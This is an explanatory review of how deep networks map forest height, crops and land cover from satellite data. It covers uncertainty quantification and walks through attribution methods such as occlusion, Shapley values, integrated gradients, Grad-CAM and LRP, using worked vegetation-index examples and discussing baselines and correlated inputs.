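# Interpretability and uncertainty quantification for deep learning in environmental remote sensing

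## How do deep networks turn satellite data into environmental maps?

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth's surface or atmosphere from a distance, today mostly from satellites. Scientists and governments use it to map things that nobody could survey everywhere on foot, such as forest height, the crops in each field or snow cover. Satellites usually record only reflected light or radar echoes, so what is on the ground has to be inferred from them. Deep neural networks now make many of these inferences. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with up to many millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match examples with known answers.

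The resulting maps can be accurate, but people can't interpret the network's parameters directly, and many networks give one value per pixel without an estimate of its possible error. Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, tries to explain why a network makes its predictions. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong those predictions may be.

### Sensors, tasks and reference data

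Passive instruments record sunlight reflected from the surface, or the heat it gives off. A multispectral camera splits the light into bands, each covering a range of wavelengths. The cameras on the European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, several in the infrared. Hyperspectral cameras record far more bands, often hundreds, and each is narrower. Active instruments send out a signal and record what comes back. Radar works at night and through cloud because it sends out its own microwaves, which pass through cloud. Sentinel-1 is the radar counterpart of Sentinel-2. Lidar measures heights by firing laser pulses and timing their return.

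Satellite images with finer detail usually cover less area and are taken less often. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the WorldView-3 satellite, whose pixels are 0.3 m wide but whose images are small and infrequent, with MODIS, which covers large areas every day in 500 m pixels. Sentinel-2 lies between them, with pixels of 10 to 60 m depending on the band and a new image about every five days. Repeated passes produce a time series, which shows seasonal changes that a single image cannot. For example, a larch and a spruce look much more alike in July than in January, when the larch is bare.

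Deep networks do three common jobs with satellite data. Scene classification gives a whole image tile one or more labels, such as "farmland" and "river". Segmentation labels every pixel separately to produce a land-cover or crop map. Regression estimates a quantity, such as tree height in metres. *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning* (Gou, Salberg and colleagues, 2024) surveys deep learning across the 55 variables that the Global Climate Observing System treats as essential, and reports that regression dominates in climate work.

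All three jobs need reference data, the known answers used to train and check a map. Some of it comes from people on the ground, such as forest inventory crews who measure individual trees, and some from experts who label images on a screen. For forest height, the main source is lidar. An aircraft can scan every tree along its route, and *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping* (2025) relies on airborne lidar, but this data exists only where someone has paid for flights. NASA's GEDI instrument, a laser on the International Space Station, covers a much larger area but samples it much more sparsely, measuring circles about 25 m across and roughly 60 m apart. The recorded position of each circle is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of just under 10 m (about the width of one Sentinel-2 pixel), according to *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026).

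### One map from start to finish

In *Capturing Temporal Dynamics in Large-Scale Canopy Tree Height Estimation*, Pauls, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) mapped the height of Europe's trees at 10 m resolution for each year from 2019 to 2022. They first picked the least cloudy optical image from Sentinel-2 for each map tile and month, then dropped the band meant for detecting thin high cloud and rescaled the other 12 so that the useful values fell between 0 and 1.

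Single radar images are noisy, so for Sentinel-1 they took each pixel's median over the whole year. Two polarisations (orientations of the radar wave) and two flight directions gave four radar values per pixel, which they repeated alongside each monthly optical image. The input for one pixel and one year is therefore 12 months of 16 values, or 192 numbers, including 48 that are the same four radar values repeated 12 times.

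The network is a 3D U-Net. Small filters slide over the stack of monthly images, across both space and time, and each combines neighbouring values into a new one. The first half of the network shrinks the images step by step, so that each value summarises a wider area, and reduces the 12 months to one layer. The second half restores the full resolution, using shortcuts that carry fine detail over from the first half. The network outputs one height per pixel.

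The team trained the network on 800,000 patches, each 2.56 km on a side. About 100 of the 65,536 pixels in a patch (0.15%) have a GEDI height, and training compares the network's output with the lidar only at those pixels. It uses the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few wildly wrong labels have less influence. The training procedure can also shift a whole GEDI track sideways by about 10 m if the track fits better there. After training, the team ran the network over the continent and smoothed each pixel's heights across the years.

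Pauls and colleagues compared their map with GEDI heights at 1,500 randomly chosen places. For 2020, counting only heights above 7 m, the average error was 4.76 m, against 5.46 m for the best earlier map they compared. Where GEDI measured 35 to 40 m, the map was about 5 m too low on average. This matters for carbon estimates because a tree's biomass increases more than proportionally with its height. Monthly images reduced the average error in smaller trial runs on several years of data, from 5.43 m for a network given one median image per year to 5.05 m for the 3D network given all 12 months.

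GEDI supplied both the training labels and the data used to test the model. The 4.76 m is therefore the average disagreement with GEDI. It includes GEDI's own errors, but a consistent error in GEDI's measurements would not show up in it.

### How satellite images differ from photographs

Most explanation methods, and many of the networks, were developed for ordinary photographs. Besides having extra bands, satellite images show the ground from above, with no natural "up", and the things of interest range from single trees to whole forests. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black-Box*, add that radar has distortions, such as speckle and radar shadow, that have no equivalent in a normal camera.

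Satellite scenes also differ from ordinary photographs in having no unimportant background, as Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. Every part of a scene belongs to some land-cover class, and one scene often holds several. A single class can also cover almost the whole scene, which limits tests that hide part of an image to see what a network relied on. Hiding the head in a photograph of a dog will probably lower a classifier's confidence, but hiding one corner of a scene that is entirely farmland reveals little, because plenty of farmland remains.

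### What counts as an explanation

An explanation may be built into a model or added afterwards. A formula that computes height as a fixed number plus a weight times the near-infrared value needs no separate explanation, because anyone can read off the weight. The same is true of a small decision tree. A random forest of hundreds of trees is hardly interpretable in this way, although remote sensing papers often treat it as the interpretable option. Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023) write in *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* that simpler models tend to be less accurate, which is why most researchers prefer to explain complex models after training. These post hoc explanations are computed by a separate procedure applied to the finished network.

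Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single case. For one pixel of the European map, it might be an attribution map, which scores how much each of the 192 inputs contributed to the predicted 22 m. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For example, one could shuffle the July images among all the pixels and record how much the average error rises. Averaging many local explanations can give a global one, but Höhl and colleagues warn that careless averaging misleads. If a band raises predicted heights in the Alps and lowers them in Portugal, its average score may be close to zero even though the network depends on it heavily.

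In every case, the explanation describes how the network makes its predictions, not what makes trees tall. High scores for the January images show at most that the predicted height depends on those images, and only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually used.

### What counts as uncertainty

An average error of 4.76 m describes the European map as a whole, but someone interested in one hillside needs to know how far off the value there may be. Part of this uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Two pixels can look identical to both satellites and still have different lidar heights because one GEDI circle was a few metres to the side and included a clearing. More examples of the same kind will not remove this uncertainty. The rest is epistemic, which means it comes from gaps in what the model has learned.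 A network trained only on European forests has little basis for estimating heights in a mangrove swamp, and training data from mangroves would help.

Gou and colleagues express the split with the law of total variance. For a new input $x$, a predicted quantity $y$ and network parameters $\theta$ that are themselves uncertain,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]).$$

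The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks, trained separately on the same data, predict 20, 22 and 24 m for one pixel, and each also estimates a noise variance of 9 m² (a standard deviation of 3 m). The average noise variance is 9 m². The variance of the three predictions around their mean of 22 m is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 m². The total variance is about 11.7 m², which gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 m.

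The formula does not separate the two terms completely. The parameters depend on the training data, so noise in those data also affects the second term. Gou and colleagues conclude that the total deserves more attention than the split because decision-makers need the total. The split is still useful for deciding whether to collect more data.

A prediction interval turns the total into a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval in the example runs from about 16 to 28 m. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. Out of 1,000 pixels with 90% intervals, about 900 should have true values inside them. If only 780 do, coverage is 78% and the intervals are too narrow. Intervals can also be too wide, since one from 0 to 100 m would contain the height of nearly every tree on Earth but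 be useless to a forester.

### What can be missing

Clouds cause the most familiar gaps. Optical satellites cannot image the ground through them, and even the least cloudy image of a month may still be cloudy. Researchers usually fill these gaps by merging a season or a year of images into one composite, but this loses the seasonal information that lowered the error in the European trials.

Whole bands or sensors may also be missing, because a satellite has failed or the available camera never had them. Pauls and colleagues found that a map made from Maxar images, with pixels of about 60 cm, had an average error of 11.25 m against GEDI, more than twice that of their own map with 10 m pixels. They think their map probably did better because of Sentinel-2's infrared bands. That is plausible, but the maps also differ in network and training labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect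 of the bands.

Labels can be sparse or wrong. In *ECHOSAT*, Pauls, Schrödter and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of mapping to the whole globe for 2018 to 2024. They report that the laser sometimes fails to reach the ground in dense canopy, and that GEDI may then record 0 m for a tree more than 30 m tall. Such errors are worst in cloudy tropical forests and among very tall trees, so they do not cancel out. GEDI was also out of operation from March 2023 to April 2024. The global map's average error fell from 5.79 m in 2023 to 4.89 m in 2024, but the team links this change to the different supply of labels, so the 2024 map is not necessarily better.

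Some regions have no labels at all. The Space Station's orbit leaves GEDI without measurements north of 51.6° N, near London's latitude. The European map still gives a height for every pixel farther north, through Scandinavia, Finland and the Baltic states, but none of the 1,500 checks could test it there. Elsewhere, label coverage depends on wealth and population, and Rolf and colleagues note that even the large global collections of labelled images are densest in populous parts of the Global North. Missing labels are the hardest of all these gaps for a map's user to notice, because a region without reference data looks as complete on the finished map as any other, whereas a cloud is visible in the input image.

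### How often researchers explain or quantify

Höhl and colleagues made the most systematic count of explanation work in remote sensing. They searched three literature databases for papers published between January 2017 and 31 October 2023. Papers that apply machine learning to remote sensing outnumbered papers on explaining the models by about 70 to 1, though this ratio is rough because it compares keyword hits. For their review, they screened 1,075 search results on explanation, kept 147 papers and added 60 from their own collections.

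Few of these papers tested their explanations. Fifteen used a quantitative measure of explanation quality, and one asked five experts in crop modelling to judge the explanations. Most of the others showed selected examples that looked sensible. In 2025, Klotz and colleagues still relied on this review to describe the state of the field, though they gave the number of quantitative studies as 16.

The review left out work on uncertainty, but a table by Gou and colleagues partly covers it. The table lists an example machine-learning study for nearly every essential climate variable. Only about a quarter of those studies quantified their uncertainty, and the examples for above-ground biomass and land cover did not.

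## How do explanation methods credit a prediction to pixels, bands and dates?

Most explanations of deep networks in remote sensing are attribution maps. Some methods make these maps by hiding inputs and recording how the output changes, while others trace the output back through the network's calculations. The methods can disagree even about a familiar remote sensing formula with only two inputs.

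Living leaves reflect much of the near-infrared light that reaches them and absorb most of the red. The normalised difference vegetation index compares the two reflectances, $N$ for near-infrared and $R$ for red:

$$f(N,R)=\frac{N-R}{N+R}.$$

A pixel of healthy crop with $N=0.45$ and $R=0.05$ has an index of 0.80, while a pixel of thinly covered soil with $N=0.25$ and $R=0.15$ has an index of 0.25. Although the formula is fully known, it does not determine how much of the 0.55 difference to attribute to each band.

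### Hiding parts of the input

Occlusion replaces part of the input with a baseline, a value that stands for "absent", and records how far the output falls. For an image $x$ and a mask $\Omega$ that covers some of its pixels, the fall in the score for class $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(\Omega)=f_c(x)-f_c(x_\Omega),$$

where $x_\Omega$ is a copy of the image with baseline values under the mask. The mask slides across the image, and a pixel's attribution is the average fall over all the mask positions that cover it. Klotz and colleagues used a window of 50 by 50 pixels and moved it 10 pixels at a time. The same procedure can hide a single band or a single month.

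In the vegetation example, the soil pixel can serve as the baseline. Changing only near-infrared to its soil value lowers the crop's index from 0.80 to 0.67, and changing only red lowers it from 0.80 to 0.50. Occlusion therefore credits near-infrared with 0.13 and red with 0.30, which add up to 0.43 of the 0.55 difference between crop and soil. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither band alone, because the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

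On satellite scenes, occlusion can give a region's contribution the wrong sign. Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle of farmland in a colour image with half-metre pixels, and the network's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, so occlusion would count that piece of field as evidence against farmland. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38. Occlusion probably failed here both because enough farmland remained outside the rectangle to identify the scene and because large black rectangles do not occur in the training images, which makes the network's response to them unpredictable.

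LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several parts at once and fits a simple model to the results. It divides the image into $M$ segments of similar pixels, makes many copies in which a random selection of segments has baseline values, and runs the network on each copy. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which segments are intact. LIME then looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

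$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\Pi_x)+\Upsilon(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the simple model and the network, $\Pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image, and $\Upsilon$ penalises complicated models. If $g$ is a linear model, $g(z)=b_0+\sum_m b_m z_m$, then $b_m$ is the attribution of segment $m$.

LIME works badly when many segments carry the same evidence. Suppose it cuts a scene into 15 segments, as Klotz and colleagues did, and farmland fills 12 of them. Hiding a few at random barely changes the score, so nearly all the copies have the same prediction and the linear model has almost no variation to fit. The coefficients come out small and similar, and the penalty can shrink them further. Copies that hide most of the farmland do change the score, but they get the least weight because they differ most from the original. The resulting map is flat, even if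 some segments matter more to the network than others. LIME is also slow because it needs many runs of the network, taking 28.6 seconds per image in these tests, compared with 2.0 seconds for occlusion.

### Sharing the credit among all combinations

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Applied to a network, the method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's credit is the change in the output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. For a set $F$ of $d$ inputs, this is

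$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$.

Two bands can change in only two orders. If near-infrared changes first, the index rises from 0.25 to 0.50, then to 0.80 when red changes, so near-infrared gets 0.25 and red 0.30. If red changes first, the index rises from 0.25 to 0.67, then to 0.80, so red gets 0.42 and near-infrared 0.13. The averages, which are the Shapley values, are 0.19 for near-infrared and 0.36 for red. They add up to 0.55, because Shapley values always sum to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline's output. Occlusion credited each band only with the increase it produces when it changes last.

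Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most networks because each added input doubles the number of combinations. Najjar (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Machine Learning for Earth Observation*, predicted the crop yield of each 10 m pixel from Sentinel-2 images. A version with one image per month used 12 bands over 24 months, or 288 values, which have about $5\times10^{86}$ combinations. Najjar instead sampled 50 random orders of the inputs to estimate the values. This still takes roughly 14,400 runs of the network per pixel, so Najjar explained only a selection of fields.

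KernelSHAP, another approximation, fits a linear model much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach Shapley values. It belongs to the SHAP family, the most common group of methods in the remote sensing papers that Höhl and colleagues reviewed. Its attributions depend on the number of runs. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) applied it to networks with 460 inputs. The attributions changed from one attempt to the next with 1,000 or 5,000 runs but became stable at 10,000.

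The method also evaluates the network on unrealistic inputs, and more runs do not fix this. To compute the credits above, it had to evaluate a surface with the near-infrared of a crop and the red of bare soil. With two bands, such a mixture might exist somewhere, but with 288 inputs, most mixtures combine values that never occur together, such as a leafy June between a bare May and a bare July. The network has learned nothing about such cases, but its outputs for them are still included in the average.

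### Following the gradient

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the change in the output per unit change in the input $x_i$, for a very small change. Software can compute it for every input in one backward pass through the network. Researchers call a map of these gradients a saliency map. For the crop pixel, the gradient is 0.4 for near-infrared and −3.6 for red, so the index is nine times as sensitive to red.

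A prediction's sensitivity to an input differs from that input's contribution to the prediction. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for a network that forecasts a simple three-variable model of convection. When the comparison included sign, sensitivities had almost no correlation with contributions measured from zero (between −0.08 and 0.02). Sensitivity may be useful for deciding where to place a more accurate sensor, but it does not explain why a particular pixel has a high predicted value.

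Multiplying each input by its gradient, a method called input × gradient, is the simplest way to turn sensitivity into contribution. It is exact for a linear model without a constant term, where each input's contribution is its weight times its value. For the crop pixel, it gives $0.45\times0.4=0.18$ for near-infrared and $0.05\times(-3.6)=-0.18$ for red. The index is 0.80, but the two scores add up to zero because the index does not change when both bands brighten by the same factor.

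Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at perhaps 100 evenly spaced points along the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the input's total change. Averaging also helps when a network is already certain. If the score for "forest" is 0.99, small changes to the tree pixels hardly move it, so the gradient is close to zero even though those pixels produced the score. The score must have risen somewhere along the line, and the average includes the gradients from there.

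The integral between the soil and crop pixels assigns 0.21 to near-infrared and 0.34 to red. The table lists the four results, the first three of which use the soil pixel as the baseline.

| Method | Near-infrared | Red | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Shapley values | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Input × gradient | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

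Shapley values and integrated gradients both account for the full 0.55 but divide it slightly differently. Higgs and colleagues note that the two methods are certain to agree only if the model is a sum of separate effects, one per input. The vegetation index and most deep networks do not have this form.

### What "absent" should mean

Changing the baseline can alter the credits much more than changing the method. Suppose the baseline is the same field two weeks earlier, when it had $N=0.35$, $R=0.05$ and an index of 0.75. Near-infrared gets all of the credit for the 0.05 rise in the index, because red has not changed. With the soil pixel as the baseline, red got almost two thirds of the credit.

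Zero is a common default baseline, but it fails for this index. With both bands at zero, the index is $0/0$, which is undefined. Setting only red to zero gives the highest possible value, 1, and setting only near-infrared to zero gives the lowest, −1. A usable baseline has to represent a surface or state that could exist. Zero reflectance describes a surface that absorbs all light, whereas a black pixel in a photograph can represent missing content. Klotz and colleagues point out that some near-infrared radiation is always present in practice, and that zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

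Zero can also mean different things in different networks. Many teams standardise their inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero becomes the average value. This is often a better reference, but the average of lakes, forests and car parks doesn't match any real surface.

The clearest experiment on baselines is a climate science study, *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). The team trained a small network on temperature maps from 70 simulations with one climate model and tested it on maps from 10 more. From a single year's map, the network estimates the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. Averaging removes most natural fluctuations, such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C, and the team explained that estimate relative to four baselines.

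| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to divide | Areas with most of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55° S and 55° N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

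Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline. The four baselines gave different maps because each map explains the prediction relative to its baseline. With 0 °C as the baseline, the maps explained why the Earth is not freezing, and much of the credit went to the warm tropics. With 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, and much of the deep tropics no longer received credit. The high latitudes received little credit in that comparison even though they had warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that the network relies little on them because their temperatures vary so much from year to year.

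The choice of baseline matters for satellite time series too. Najjar tried two baselines on soybean fields in Argentina. One was the dataset average, and the other set every value to −1, the network's code for dates without an image. With the average, the map for a single band and month was positive in the high-yielding parts of a field and negative in the low-yielding parts. With −1, each map was entirely positive or entirely negative. Both results are legitimate, but the average is more useful because it explains why one part of a field yields less than usual, whereas the −1 baseline mostly measures the effect of having an image at all.

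If no single baseline can be justified, one can draw many from the dataset and average the attributions computed against each, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) proposes. Every baseline is then a real case, but the result is less specific because it compares the pixel with a mixture of everything else in the data.

### Tracing a prediction back through the layers

Grad-CAM stops partway back through the network. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, and it uses the last layer of such filters. Each filter $p$ produces a small map $A^p$ of where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $Y_c$ over all $Z$ positions of that map to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted maps:

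$$\omega_p=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^p_{j,k}},\qquad \Phi=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_p\omega_p A^p\Big).$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class. The method is fast (0.12 seconds per image in the tests by Klotz and colleagues), but its maps are coarse. In a standard ResNet, the type of network they tested, a Sentinel-2 image of 120 by 120 pixels shrinks to 4 by 4 positions by the last layer, so each position represents about 300 m of ground. Earlier layers also mix the bands together, so Grad-CAM cannot credit them separately.

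Averaging the gradients causes a further problem when a scene contains several objects. Suppose one filter responds equally to two ships of the same size, but the score for "harbour" has a gradient of 0.9 at one ship and 0.1 at the other. The filter gets a single weight, so both ships appear equally bright. If the gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, the average is zero and the filter highlights neither ship. Klotz and colleagues derive this effect from the formula and cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one. They still recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it scored well overall in their tests.

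Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes all the way back to the input. It starts with the output itself and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed on the way forward. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and a connection of weight $w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its contribution is $z_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$, and its relevance is

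$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon+\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}R_k.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero. Take an output neuron that receives contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. LRP returns 3, 2 and −1. A common variant passes back only positive contributions and returns 2.4, 1.6 and 0, which also add up to 4. This can suit a classifier if the aim is to find evidence for a class. It is misleading for a quantity such as tree height, because it hides the inputs that lower the estimate and rescales the others to compensate. Higgs and colleagues warn against such rules where the balance of positive and negative effects matters.

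The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to $\epsilon$ and to constant terms in the network. A class that covers many pixels therefore has less relevance per pixel and looks faint on the map. If farmland and buildings both score 0.9, and farmland covers ten times as many pixels, each farmland pixel gets about a tenth as much relevance. In an example from Klotz and colleagues with nearly equal scores, relevance reached 0.02 per pixel for agricultural land and 0.18 for urban land. A reader who compared the two maps on one colour scale might conclude that the network had hardly used the fields. Adding up the relevance over each class avoids this mistake, but requires a map of where the classes are.

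LRP also has a baseline, although the user does not choose it. In ReLU networks, its basic rule gives nearly the same result as input × gradient, and both measure contributions relative to zero. An input of zero therefore always gets zero credit, even if that value determined the prediction.

DeepLIFT uses a similar backward pass but makes the baseline explicit. It runs the network twice, on the actual input and on the baseline, and shares out the difference between the outputs. In place of the contributions, it uses their differences $\Delta z_{jk}=w_{jk}(a_j-a_j')$, where $a_j'$ is the neuron's activation for the baseline:

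$$r_j=\sum_k\frac{\Delta z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}\Delta z_{j'k}}r_k.$$

Suppose the neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −1 has contributions of 1, 2 and −1 for the baseline. Its output differs by 2, and DeepLIFT attributes the whole difference to the first input because the other two contribute the same amount in both runs. DeepLIFT depends on this comparison, so an unrealistic baseline distorts its results in the same way as it distorts those of occlusion.

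### Attention weights and prototypes

Some networks contain numbers that look like ready-made attributions. In a transformer that reads a time series, an attention layer turns each date $t$ into a vector $v_t$, gives it a weight $a_t$, and outputs the sum $\sum_t a_tv_t$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so plotting them against the calendar seems to show which dates matter.

Researchers disagree about whether a plot of attention weights explains anything. In its favour, the weights are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, and a date with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. But a large weight on a small value has little effect. Suppose the vectors for May, June and July are the single numbers 1, 10 and 0, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The contributions are 0.7, 2 and 0, so June matters most although May has the largest weight. In deeper layers, the vector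 labelled "June" may also contain information that earlier layers took from May. Different sets of weights can also lead to the same output. Attention weights show how one layer combined its inputs, but measuring each date's contribution to the prediction still requires hiding dates or computing gradients.

Prototype models build the explanation into the network by comparing a new image with typical examples. They compare embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent images. Höhl and colleagues describe a design that groups the embeddings during training and uses the centre of each group as a prototype, which people can inspect by looking at images from that group. The network then classifies a tile as orchard because it resembles known orchards. A farmer may find this easier to judge than a heatmap. However, because the network measures resemblance between embeddings, the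 examples do not show whether it depends on tree spacing, soil colour or season.

### When bands and dates repeat each other

All the attribution methods give each input its own score, but neighbouring bands and dates often carry nearly the same information. The European height map is an extreme case because its network receives the same four radar values alongside each of the 12 monthly images. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two such copies, which are always equal, and consider three possible networks:

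$$f_A=2x_1,\qquad f_B=x_1+x_2,\qquad f_C=5x_1-3x_2.$$

Networks A, B and C give the same prediction for every real pixel, so data cannot show which is right. When the radar value is 1 above the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients credit the two copies with 2 and 0 in network A, 1 and 1 in B, and 5 and −3 in C. Each answer is correct for its own network, but none supports a statement such as "the January radar matters more than the July radar".

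Krell and colleagues measured this effect with artificial maps of sea-surface temperature. They computed the target by applying a separate known function to each of the 460 ocean cells and adding up the results, so they knew every cell's true contribution. They then trained 10 networks for each combination of nine increasingly strong levels of correlation between cells and four training-set sizes, 360 networks in all. The 10 networks in each group differed only in their random starting values.

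With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the attributions and the truth, but agreement varied much more, with some explanations nearly right and others poor. With a million maps, the networks came very close to the true function and the attributions were almost perfect at every level of correlation. Scores on tests of whether the attributions matched each network's behaviour did not fall as the correlations grew, so Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had mostly learned different functions, like A, B and C above. Their target function had no interactions between cells, which makes it easier to explain than most real ones.

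Explanations that agreed across networks also tended to match the truth. When the truth is unknown, researchers can therefore train the same network several times from different random starts and compare the maps. If the credit moves from one band to another between runs, it is weak evidence about the landscape.

The same difficulty arises with real satellite inputs, which overlap without being exact copies. Najjar applied eight attribution methods to one soybean network. The methods broadly agreed on which months mattered but showed no clear pattern of agreement on the bands, perhaps partly because neighbouring bands overlap. *K-STEMIT* (2026), which estimates the thickness of buried ice layers from radar and climate data, found that snow mass balance and surface temperature were strongly correlated, as were melting and refreezing. Correlated inputs can improve an estimate less together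 than their separate effects suggest, so the best set of inputs did not necessarily contain those most closely related to thickness.

*Concept Tree* (2019) notes that many methods for selecting inputs give each member of a correlated group a weight inversely proportional to the group's size. A sensor with 12 similar images may therefore look unimportant on every date, while a sensor with one image keeps all its credit on that image.

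Grouping removes much of the ambiguity. For a group $G$, the simplest credit is the sum over its members, a rule set out in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021):

$$\phi_G=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i.$$

The sum for the two radar copies is 2 in all three networks. One can also treat the group as a single input from the start and hide or restore its members together, so the network is never evaluated on copies with different values. Krell and colleagues tried both approaches on square blocks of cells and found that explaining blocks instead of single cells substantially reduced the variation between networks.

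Credits have to be summed with their signs. Najjar added up credits by growth stage, such as emergence or flowering, which makes fields with different sowing dates comparable and gives agronomists something they can check. But these totals used absolute values, which give 2, 2 and 8 for networks A, B and C and so bring back the ambiguity that grouping should remove. In the soybean fields, stages with more satellite images also tended to get more credit, which makes it hard to separate a stage's importance from its length.

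A group's total importance can also be small because the effects of its inputs cancel out, leaving the predictions unchanged. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) examined two inputs with opposite effects and found that their joint importance fell to zero as their correlation approached one, even though each input still had a strong effect of its own in the model.

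It is not obvious which inputs to group together. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) suggests sensors and time lags as natural groups, and says grouping is especially useful when correlations are high within groups and low between them. Satellite data rarely meet this condition. The July near-infrared value, for example, is correlated with both the August near-infrared value and the other July bands, so grouping by band or by month puts some correlated inputs in different groups.

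Krell and colleagues recall earlier work on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, in which changing the size of the groups of inputs could lead to completely opposite descriptions of the model. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, which uses FogNet as its test case, recommends comparing several groupings to see where they agree. For the European height map, one could group the inputs by month, by band and by sensor. If blocks of neighbouring pixels matter much more than the same pixels individually, the network probably relies on patterns wider than a pixel, such as the texture of a forest canopy.

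## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

Anyone with lidar data can check a map of tree heights, but there is normally nothing to check an attribution map against, because nobody knows in advance how the network reaches its output.

Most papers judge an explanation by whether its map looks sensible, but a sensible map may still be wrong about the network. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears and nose. People recognise cats by these features, but that does not prove that the network did. Conversely, a map that highlights the water around a ship may look wrong but be right, because ships are nearly always surrounded by water and a network can easily learn to use it.

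An explanation can also be "right" in two senses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the inputs that determine the answer in the world from the inputs that influence the model. Suppose one pixel records a crop's reflectance plus some haze, and a neighbouring pixel records only the same haze. A good network subtracts the second from the first, so it uses the haze pixel even though that pixel by itself contains no information about the crop. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests explanation methods on artificial images with such pixels, called suppressors, and counts only the object's own pixels as important. Marking the haze pixel as important is an error by that standard, but correct if the explanation is judged by how faithfully it describes the model.

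### Problems with a known answer

One way to know the true attribution is to invent the problem, as Krell and colleagues did with their artificial temperature maps. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes had already used this design, with a million maps of 458 grid cells and correlations between places taken from real observations. Each cell $i$ has its own function $C_i$, made of straight pieces and equal to zero at the average temperature, and the quantity to predict is the sum

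$$F(x)=\sum_i C_i(x_i).$$

With average temperatures as the baseline, the true contribution of cell $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained just over 99% of the variance in the remaining 100,000, so it had learned something very close to $F$. On those test maps, the attributions from occlusion, input × gradient, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The average for plain gradients was about zero, as expected, because they measure sensitivity, not contributions.

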